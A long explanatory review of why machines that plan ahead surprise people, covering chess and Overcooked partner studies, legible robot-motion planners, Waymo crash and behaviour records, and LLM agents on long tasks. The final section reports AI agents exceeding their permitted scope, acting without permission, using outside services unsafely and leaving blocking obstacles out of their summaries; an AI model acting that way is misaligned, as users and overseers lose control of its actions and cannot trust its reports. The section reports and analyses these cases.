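A more direct test would keep the same network, change only the search limit and ask people to predict the program's next move. Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey suggests that chess research has concentrated on other questions. They classified 84 groups of related studies from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing a move, 17 dealt with strategic planning, and only seven assessed how well people and AI complement each other.

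The expector also depends on an accurate model of its partner. Hamade and colleagues paired it with programs that imitated 23 individual players, but the expector still relied on a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it was reliably ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. When they replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, the expector's team scored only 44 per cent. The weakened version played at Maia's level but made different kinds of moves.

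All the partners were programs. Maia chooses its move from the position without predicting what its partner will do, so it cannot experience an automation surprise, though its partner can leave it in a difficult position. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an operator who has to take over from a machine than about an officer watching one from another ship.

### Coordination in a cooking game

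*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why a program trained against copies of itself can beat people but fail to work with them. In one example of a contest, the program picks the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program picks an option worth 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

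Researchers tested agents in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Another trained with a program that the researchers had built to imitate people, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen.

Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation program scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

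Those habits were mostly rigid conventions. In one kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself used only one of the two pots, and it stood waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such agents usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until the people gave way. This could baffle a person, even though the agent was not looking further ahead than the person was.

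The researchers also tested a planner that calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and recalculated it after every action. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with a program that imitated people, largely because its plan relied on the partner moving as efficiently as possible. A planner with an exact model of the partner did much better. Both planners were designed to get nearly optimal results, so the improvement probably came from predicting the partner correctly, not from a shorter look-ahead. But when the model was slightly wrong, the planner got stuck in loops. The researchers could run these tests in only two kitchens.

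Like the chess results, these results suggest that what a machine assumes other people will do may matter more than how far it looks ahead. A ship that plans three hours ahead could have similar problems if it assumes that every other vessel will take the most efficient route.

### Team performance and preference

People may also dislike working with a machine that performs well. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played an online game in which a person and a program catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each person tried two of five programs and chose the one they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many. The order varied between people.

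All five programs planned sequences of up to three targets, so look-ahead did not vary. They differed in how they took the person into account. The last three programs in the table also avoided the target the person was pursuing.

| What the program did | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the person | 20% | 23% |
| Avoided the person's target | 65% | 62% |
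| Kept to the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The program that ignored the person had the best team score when targets were scarce, closely followed by the one that simply avoided the person's target. With many targets, the second program scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Avoiding the person's target therefore lowered the team score little or not at all.

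People's ratings of how well they understood the program's intentions did not differ between programs. One likely reason is that a marker on the screen showed which target the program was pursuing. People rejected the inconsiderate program because it took targets they were after and scored much more than they did. Since people can understand a machine's intentions and still dislike it, preference is a poor measure of surprise.

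Each program in the study switched to a new plan only if it was worth at least 20 per cent more than the current one. In pilot studies, people found the program erratic when this threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher. Designers of ship software that ignores small forecast changes would face the same trade-off.

### Teaching people the machine's ideas

Another remedy is to teach people to understand the machine's behaviour instead of changing it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with four chess grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800.

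The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns, or "concepts", that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

The grandmasters first solved a set of these puzzles without help. Next, they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

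| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but did not trust it enough to play it.

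One puzzle comes close to a surprise caused by foresight. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn could attack it, planning to retreat to another square on the next move. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the second square, which looks more natural. AlphaZero's detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the cover around the enemy king. In one line of play, White can then sacrifice the queen four moves later and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

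The grandmaster understood the detour after seeing the calculation and called it "clever". A longer look-ahead may not be the whole explanation, because Schut and colleagues were looking for new knowledge and ways of reasoning, not the effects of sheer computing power. They suspect that people's habits limit which ideas they consider in a position. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones. This is slight evidence that seeing the reasons for a machine's past moves can help a person predict later ones.

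## Experiments with robots that plan to be predictable

Some robot planners give up some efficiency so that people watching the robot can more easily foresee what it will do. Participants in several experiments with these planners had to say what the robot would do next, a task that few of the cockpit and chess studies included.

### Scoring a reach

A planner of this kind needs a model of what the observer expects. Dragan and colleagues assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient, so the more a path costs, the less they expect it. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as:

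predictability = exp(−C)

Legibility depends on what an observer can infer from the start of the motion. For each possible goal G, the observer works out how much of a detour the path so far would be:

detour(G) = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

P(G) = exp(−detour(G)) / sum of exp(−detour(g)) over all possible goals g

This assumes that all goals seemed equally likely at the start. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part.

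Suppose two objects stand 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, a green one 10 cm to the right and a red one 10 cm to the left. The robot is reaching for the green one, and each centimetre its hand moves adds a penalty of one unit.

| | Straight reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position after 15 cm of forward movement | 2.5 cm to the right | 10 cm to the right |
| Probability that the goal is green | 75% | 99% |
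| Length of the whole path | 60.8 cm | 63.0 cm |

The wide reach is 2.2 cm longer, which cuts its predictability score to about a ninth of the straight reach's.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, taking either a direct or a wide path to a goal. Some people drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Overall, people rated the direct paths 0.8 points closer to their expectations on a seven-point scale, but identified the goal sooner from the wide ones. Both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

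In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, wider, more exaggerated paths helped people recognise the robot's goal, but only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient the path could be.

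### Passing people in a corridor

A robot can also communicate the wrong thing clearly. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot, all planning three seconds ahead.

| What the robot signalled | Time before closest approach when a comfortable gap was assured | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
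|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| The same, by a different method | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing. In a corridor, heading straight for the far end is both the most predictable and the most legible motion, but people already know the robot is going there. They needed to know which side it would pass on. Similarly, an officer on a nearby ship may care less about which port an autonomous ship is heading for than about whether it will pass ahead or astern.

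The times in the table do not prove that people understood the robot sooner, because a robot that moves aside early creates the gap by itself. People rated all five versions similarly on how quickly they could tell where the robot was going. In a second study, another 45 people answered questions on a phone as they walked. They still moved more smoothly around the robot that used the last method in the table than around the one that signalled nothing, but they rated the two about equally.

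Movement is also a weak signal compared with words. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to choose its next action from six options. People were right about 14 per cent of the time when the robot gave no signal, which is no better than guessing. Leaning, crouching and similar movements raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and written text to 88. The text and speech named the coming action. Nobody had optimised the movements to be legible, and Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overstate how well text and speech would work in person.

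### Plans that reveal their own ending

People often know a robot's goal but not how it will get there. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, wanted to prevent automation surprises in such cases. They call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the goal can infer the rest of the plan from its first t actions:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions)

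When t is 0, the observer has to guess the whole plan from the goal, which is ordinary predictability. The model of the observer is the same kind as in the ship example, but uses costs instead of values:

P(ending) = exp(−β × cost of that ending) / sum of exp(−β × cost of e) over all possible endings e

The planner then works as follows:

1. It lists the complete plans that achieve the goal.
2. For each plan, it finds all the ways the robot could finish after the first t actions.
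3. It calculates the probability that the observer would give to the plan's actual ending.
4. It chooses the plan for which this probability is highest.

Suppose a robot can start with action A, after which the possible endings cost 10, 10.2 and 10.4. With β = 1, the observer gives the lowest-cost ending a probability of 0.40. Starting with B costs one unit more but leaves endings that cost 10, 13 and 14, so the observer gives the lowest-cost ending a probability of 0.94. An efficient planner starts with A, but a 1-predictable planner starts with B because the observer can then predict the ending more easily.

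The formula does not include the cost of the first t actions, because the observer has already seen them. The planner would therefore start with B even if B cost 50 units more than A.

Fisac and colleagues tested three planners online with 200 people, after excluding 42 who failed attention checks. A robot had to visit five or six targets, and people saw it visit none, one or two of them before predicting the order of the rest. One planner chose the shortest route, and the other two produced 1-predictable and 2-predictable plans.

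People generally predicted best when the planner's t matched the number of targets they had seen, although the 2-predictable robot's lead over the 1-predictable one was not statistically significant. The model's probabilities correlated strongly with people's success rates (r = 0.87). However, the researchers chose the 15 layouts in which t-predictable planning should help most, so the average benefit would probably be smaller.

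The 2-predictable robot's opening moves frustrated people. One person who saw fewer than two of those moves wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted combination of predictability at every stage.

In a second study, 14 people each steered a small toy robot alongside a larger autonomous one. The large robot visited five targets, and the person had to reach the last three before it did to jam a sensor at each. People succeeded more often when the large robot used a 1-predictable plan than when it took the shortest route (p < 0.001). Twelve of the 14 preferred the 1-predictable version, and it scored 0.87 points higher on average in the questionnaire.

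Both versions planned the entire route before moving, so the more predictable robot still looked just as far ahead. It became more predictable partly by making a first move that could seem odd. A ship that did the same would make a puzzling turn that made the rest of its route obvious, which would help only the officers who kept watching.

### Staying close to the expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compare the robot's plan with the one a person expects. The planner minimises:

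cost of the plan + distance between the plan and the expected plan

The distance combines three measures: how many actions the plans share, how many causal links they share (cases where one action makes the next possible), and how similar the robot's situations are along the way. One measure alone can miss a difference that bothers people. For example, a car that signals left after changing lanes performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the two plans are identical on the first measure.

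The researchers surveyed 20 licensed drivers on how an autonomous car should behave and built the expected plans from the majority answers. The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not. The researchers then trained a program to predict these marks from the three distances.

Ten people then judged plans for 13 new driving problems. In all 13, they marked a larger share of actions as explicable in the new planner's solution than in the most efficient one. In seven, the more explicable plan was less efficient. The participants judged actions only after seeing them, so the study does not show whether they could have predicted those actions.

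In a second test, a delivery robot had to carry drinks and electronic devices. The most efficient plan put both on one tray, while the explicable plan used separate trips, which people expected because a drink might spill on a device. The extra effort therefore served partly to reduce a real risk that the robot's model had underestimated.

The opposite approach is to keep the efficient plan and explain it, so that the person's expectations change. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that explanations give people more to think about and cannot be delivered in some settings. To limit this burden, the robot in the 2025 paper *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* chooses the statement that would most improve the user's understanding of the robot.

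Many trained programs cannot explain their actions because they have no plan that people can understand. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program to predict an agent's next moves from recordings of its past games. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, they displayed these predictions as arrows on the screen, without giving the agent's reasons. Teams performed better and people were more aware of what their partner was doing, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

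### Putting a price on surprise

These methods are variations on one idea, which is to subtract a penalty for unexpected behaviour from the value of an action. With the surprisal measure, the planner picks the action a with the highest:

V(a, H) − λ × surprisal(a)

λ is the number of points the planner will give up to avoid one bit of surprise. In the ship example, the officer, who looks less far ahead, scores keeping course at 0 and turning at −2. When β is 1, these scores give a surprisal of 0.18 bits for keeping course and 3.07 bits for turning. Over the ship's longer horizon, keeping course is worth 0 and turning is worth +3.

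| λ | Keep course | Turn | Ship's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Turn |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 1.47 | Turn |
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.07 | Turn |
| 1.5 | −0.27 | −1.60 | Keep course |

Turning is worth 3 points more than keeping course but is 2.885 bits more surprising. The planner therefore keeps course once λ exceeds 3 / 2.885, or about 1.04. If the officer trusts the ship more and β is 2, the difference in surprisal doubles and the threshold falls to 0.52.

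The penalty still allows some early turns. If the distant conflict were serious enough to make turning worth +48, the ship would turn unless λ exceeded 16.6. A moderate λ mainly removes surprising manoeuvres with small benefits.

A third option can reduce the trade-off. Suppose slowing down looks slightly wasteful to the officer, at −0.5, but is worth +2 over the longer horizon. With β and λ both set to 1, the totals are −0.80 for keeping course, −0.69 for turning and +0.48 for slowing down. The ship therefore slows down and gives up only one point.

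Informing the officer can lower the surprisal without changing the manoeuvre. If the officer knew about the distant conflict and could work out its consequences, the turn's surprisal would be only 0.07 bits, so the ship could make the turn and keep nearly all of the 3 points, even at a high λ.

### Search held close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied a similar penalty to games. They started with a program that imitates human moves, such as the chess program Maia, and added a search through future positions. The search maximises:

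expected reward − λ × KL(machine's choices, human choices)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the machine always picks the same move in a position, the divergence is the surprisal of that move for someone who expects human play. The version for chess and Go measures the divergence in the opposite direction, but it too pulls the search towards human moves.

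This can improve play without making it look strange because many positions offer several moves of similar value. The program can then choose the move a human would be most likely to play, with little loss of strength. When one move is much better than the rest, its value outweighs the penalty for departing from human habit.

In chess, the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900–1999 predicted 53.2 per cent of such players' moves. Adding a short search raised this to 54.3 per cent, but accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent when the pull towards human moves was weakest. In Go, adding search raised accuracy from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent at best. The programs that combined imitation with search won more than 85 per cent of games against the imitation programs alone.

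Searching ahead made the programs more humanlike. People look ahead too, and pure imitation misses some of what they find. The improvement was larger for stronger players, and Jacob and colleagues think this may be because those players plan more deeply. A ship that only copied officers' typical reactions could therefore be less humanlike than one that also planned a little.

The chess and Go results show that the programs improved on imitation, but they don't show that the programs kept the strength of the best engines. The board game Diplomacy is a closer test because the researchers compared searches with and without the penalty. In a version where seven players move at once without talking, a small penalty raised the score by about 5 per cent and the accuracy in predicting human moves by about 6 per cent. With a larger penalty, the search predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation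 program and scored 1.4 times as much. Even the search without a penalty considered only moves that the imitation program rated as likely, so all the programs had some bias towards human play.

These experiments measured whether the programs chose the moves people had chosen. They did not test whether people could predict a program's move. Someone who knows the opponent is a computer may expect it to play differently from a person.

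### When the model of the observer is wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa's formula failed for the robot HERB, because people did not find its direct reach more predictable than its wide one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, and each described a different path. One thought the robot's hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. They disagreed about what the robot could do, so no single cost function would have matched all their expectations.

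Newer methods try to learn what observers infer instead of assuming it. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes this shift and notes that one recent method still needs someone to set the strength of the legibility effect by hand. Learning from a group can also hide disagreement. In the car study, two of the eight questions divided the drivers almost evenly, and Kulkarni and colleagues left both out of the model.

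In Porathe's example, the most important error would be misjudging how far ahead the observer looks. Fisac and colleagues assume that people compare complete plans. Their observer may be wrong about which plan is best but never stops looking after a few steps. A ship that used this model would calculate that its turn was hardly surprising and go ahead, however much it puzzled an officer who looked only a few steps ahead.

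Wrongly assuming that the officer has a short view is also harmful. With λ at 1.5, a ship that makes this mistake keeps course and loses 3 points. An officer who knows about the distant conflict expects it to turn, so keeping course surprises that officer by 4.4 bits. If one officer of each kind is watching, turning causes an average of 1.6 bits of surprise and keeping course causes 2.3. None of these user studies varied how far ahead the robot planned, so they do not test which model would work best for a ship that plans far ahead.

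Longer tasks make the calculations harder, because a robot can visit five remaining targets in 120 orders but ten in about 3.6 million. Fisac and colleagues save time by considering only the most efficient endings. In 242 of 270 test layouts, this shortcut picked the same 1-predictable plan as the full calculation. People cannot compare millions of endings either, and Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as a task gets harder.

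Averaging over a long task can also hide a surprise. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability as the average log probability per step, which is average surprisal with the sign reversed. Suppose a three-hour voyage has 18 ten-minute steps, each with the same odds as in the ship example. A single unexpected turn raises the average surprisal only from 0.18 to 0.34 bits per step, although the turn itself has a surprisal of 3.1 bits for the officer who sees it.

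## Automated cars and AI agents in use

Thousands of automated cars now carry passengers in US cities. The drivers and pedestrians around them are bystanders, like the officer in Porathe's example. Software agents built on language models also act on their own, but their users are operators because they set the task and can stop the agent. Both kinds of system have surprised people in everyday use, and the reasons can sometimes be found in the records.

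### Hit from behind

If automated cars often brake when nobody expects it, other drivers should run into them more often. US crash records seem to fit this. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed the crash reports that makers and operators of automated driving systems (ADS) must send to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. In 97 per cent of the 446 rear-end crashes up to June 2025, another vehicle ran into the automated car.

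That percentage can be high even if other drivers rarely hit automated cars, because a car that hardly ever runs into anyone will be the struck vehicle in most of its rear-end crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared crashes per mile for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, with those for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into Waymos 40 per cent less often.

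Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers' rate for each can be set to 1. On that scale, Waymo's rates are 0.09 for striking and 0.60 for being struck. Its cars would be the struck vehicle in 87 per cent of their rear-end crashes, even though other drivers hit them less often than they hit ordinary cars.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports a similar result without using mileage. Among rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12. The rates that Teoh and colleagues found imply a ratio of 0.15.

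Older figures were much worse. In early road tests, other drivers rear-ended automated cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars, although the gap was smaller on similar kinds of street. The newer comparison covers one company's driverless cars and only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much the cars improved.

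A low crash rate also doesn't prove the cars are easy to predict. Drivers who recognise a robotaxi may leave more space behind it because they expect it to brake oddly, much as people in the Portuguese ship experiment tended to give crewless ships more room.

### Whether unusual braking explains the crashes

The robotics researcher Missy Cummings thinks automated cars are partly to blame when other drivers hit them. According to Land Line, a magazine for truckers, Cummings examined more than 200 crashes involving three companies over two years. In nearly half, another driver had hit the automated car from behind, and Cummings suspected "phantom braking", an abrupt stop for no apparent reason, in many of those.

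In Wiacek's data, 78 per cent of driverless cars hit from behind had stopped before the crash, 13 per cent were moving at a lower constant speed and 9 per cent were slowing down. Among cars with a safety driver on board, 17 per cent were slowing down. The analysts also sorted the crashes by why the car was stopped or slow. Most of the categories, such as red lights, traffic jams and stop signs, were things a driver behind could see.

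Braking may still have caused more than 9 per cent of the driverless crashes, because a car that brakes hard, stops and is hit a second later counts as stopped rather than braking.

Jang considered whether abrupt braking could distort the ratio of times driverless cars hit another vehicle to times they were hit, and found no sign of this in the data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary at impact 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles. But a car hit while braking is still moving, so unexpected braking would also lower the stationary share, and the comparison doesn't settle the question.

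The written descriptions of these crashes are little help, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to work out from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model gave that answer in only seven. Jang concluded that the operators' framing had biased the model's answers. The operators' descriptions are even less likely to record that the driver behind was confused.

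Foresight is an unlikely cause of abrupt braking. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a steady deceleration of:

deceleration = v² / (2d)

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour that starts braking 60 metres before an obstacle must slow by 1.5 metres per second every second to stop in time, which is gentle. If it starts braking at 25 metres, it must slow by 3.6 metres per second every second. A car that looks further ahead can therefore brake more gently and give the driver behind more time to react.

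An early, gentle stop might puzzle a driver who cannot see the obstacle, but it would rarely cause a crash. A sudden stop suggests that the car detected something late or reacted to something that was not there.

### Measuring surprise in traffic

Crash counts leave out every surprise that ends with someone braking in time. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) proposed measuring surprise from the gap between predicted and observed movement. They used a program trained on real traffic to predict the possible positions of each road user over the next few seconds and how probable each position was.

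Surprisal works badly on such predictions for two reasons:

- It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens.
- It depends on how finely the program divides the road, as it did with a ship's possible turns. Halving the size of each position adds about one bit.

The researchers' alternative is Residual Information:

Residual Information = log(P(most likely outcome) / P(what happened))

In the earlier ship example, keeping course now scores 0 instead of 0.18 bits, and turning scores 2.9 bits instead of 3.1. Dividing the outcomes more finely has little effect on the scores, because both probabilities shrink together.

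Residual Information compares an observation with an earlier prediction. Another approach compares two predictions about the same future moment, one made before new evidence arrives and one made after. If a car brakes hard, the prediction of where it will be changes before its position has changed much, so this method can detect the surprise earlier. The usual version, Bayesian surprise, measures any change in the prediction, even one that only confirms one of several outcomes people already thought likely.

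Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore designed a measure called Antithesis, which counts an outcome only if it was previously unexpected and has become more likely:

Antithesis = sum of P(new) × log(P(new) / P(old)) over those outcomes

Under one definition, an outcome is unexpected if the logarithm of the probability assigned to it beforehand is below the average for that prediction. For example, a driver behind a car with its indicator on might think it 49 per cent likely to change lanes, 49 per cent likely to stay in its lane because its driver forgot to turn the indicator off, and 2 per cent likely to brake hard. Only hard braking would be unexpected under this definition.

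| New probabilities | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes 99%, stay 0.9%, brake 0.1% | 0.9 bits | 0 |
| Change lanes 5%, stay 5%, brake 90% | 4.6 bits | 4.9 bits |

The lane change resolves a doubt without surprising anyone, and only Antithesis scores it as zero.

The researchers applied the measures to two events that Waymo's sensors had recorded: a driver suddenly cutting in front of another car, and a driver stopping abruptly during a right turn. The peaks in Antithesis were higher and began earlier when the researchers compared predictions made further apart in time.

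The demonstration used two selected events, and nobody asked the drivers how surprised they were. Other vehicles, not the Waymos, caused both surprises. The researchers suggest also using the measures to assess automated cars during development and on the road.

Like surprisal, these scores do not show what caused a surprise, so a car that brakes for a distant hazard could score the same as one that brakes for nothing. The program predicts from a Waymo's sensor data, which may include things the driver behind cannot see. An investigator could repeat the calculation using only what that driver could see, and then vary how far ahead the model predicts.

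### Cars that drive more like people

For years, Waymos were known for being cautious. In 2025, the company made them more assertive, partly to make them easier for other people to predict. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reported that Waymo wanted its cars to blend in. SFist (2025) described one new behavior: a car starts rolling at a crosswalk once a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. Many drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules.

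Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, spoke to people who had noticed the change in how the cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic in a busy city. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymos now do too.

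Some passengers liked the change. One had avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now thought they drove as well as an Uber driver.

Waymo's automated cars have surprised people. One began to accelerate while Marc Schreiber was still on the crosswalk, as soon as he had passed the front of it. He was "taken off guard" because he had learned to expect a Waymo to wait, though a human driver might have done the same. He guessed that the company had changed the programming. Sophia Yen saw two Waymos change lanes at the same moment in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes.

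Making a machine more humanlike can therefore surprise people for a while, because their mental models come from how the machine used to behave. A software update can change a whole fleet at once without anyone on the street knowing. This problem has little to do with foresight. The car that startled Schreiber presumably predicted that he would keep walking, but that forecast covered only a second or two, and he already knew where he was going.

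Automated cars that drive more like people may also break traffic rules as people do. Bindley reports that a Waymo set off out of turn at a four-way stop and then changed lanes without signalling. A resident had heard of another that rolled through a stop sign, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno were talking about how Waymos had begun to drive more like humans when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

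The officers could not issue a ticket, because California law allowed them to cite only a human driver. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

None of this proves that the cars learned to break rules from human drivers. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents, and an illegal U-turn could equally come from a misread sign or a map error. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck is the only rule-bending the company has explained as deliberate.

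### School buses and construction zones

Some of the most serious complaints about Waymos concern school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its software in November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after that change, and in November 2026 it began to investigate whether the fix had worked.

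*Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) describes a case that investigators have traced in detail. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

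A car that waits correctly for a school bus and then passes it is harder for onlookers to understand than one that never stops. This car left because a person several states away gave it wrong information. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car's action was not unusual on that street. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that the company's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

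On 17 November 2026, California banned Waymos from its freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state called them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026). Cones and temporary signs in these zones replace the lanes a car normally follows, so the cause is more likely to be wrong or incomplete information about the road than a car predicting events far ahead.

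As Waymo expands, its cars encounter more unfamiliar situations. By August 2026 the company was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they had not been programmed to handle. Local drivers may find the same situations easy because they can reason from experience that the cars lack.

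### AI agents on long tasks

An agent based on a language model works in a loop. The user describes a task, such as fixing a program or preparing a report. The model reads the relevant files, takes an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. It may repeat this hundreds of times before it writes a summary. Users can often open a record of every step, but many read only the summary and a few of the steps.

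A longer task gives an agent more chances to surprise its user, even if the agent plans no further ahead. Suppose each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being one the user would find strange. A task of 200 actions would then have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one such action. The length of a task is therefore separate from how far ahead the agent plans, although people often describe both as a "long horizon".

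OpenAI tests whether its models, when acting as agents, go beyond the limits of a task that is very difficult or impossible. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its permitted scope in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at finishing complex tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI decided not to release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

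In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made such omissions much less common. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's technical report, which describes the models as more likely to leave out known obstacles but similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

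An AI agent that does not report an obstacle can surprise its user much as cockpit automation surprises pilots. A user who reads that a report is complete has no reason to doubt it, and finds the gap only later, perhaps when a client asks about the missing figures. The agent's final summary is like a weak cockpit display. A summary that mentioned the obstacle would prevent the surprise without changing how far ahead the agent plans.

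Exceeding the permitted scope has a different cause. The agent in effect gives more weight than the user does to finishing the task, or less to staying within its limits. In the notation used for the ship, the agent and the user differ in their scores, not in the number of steps.

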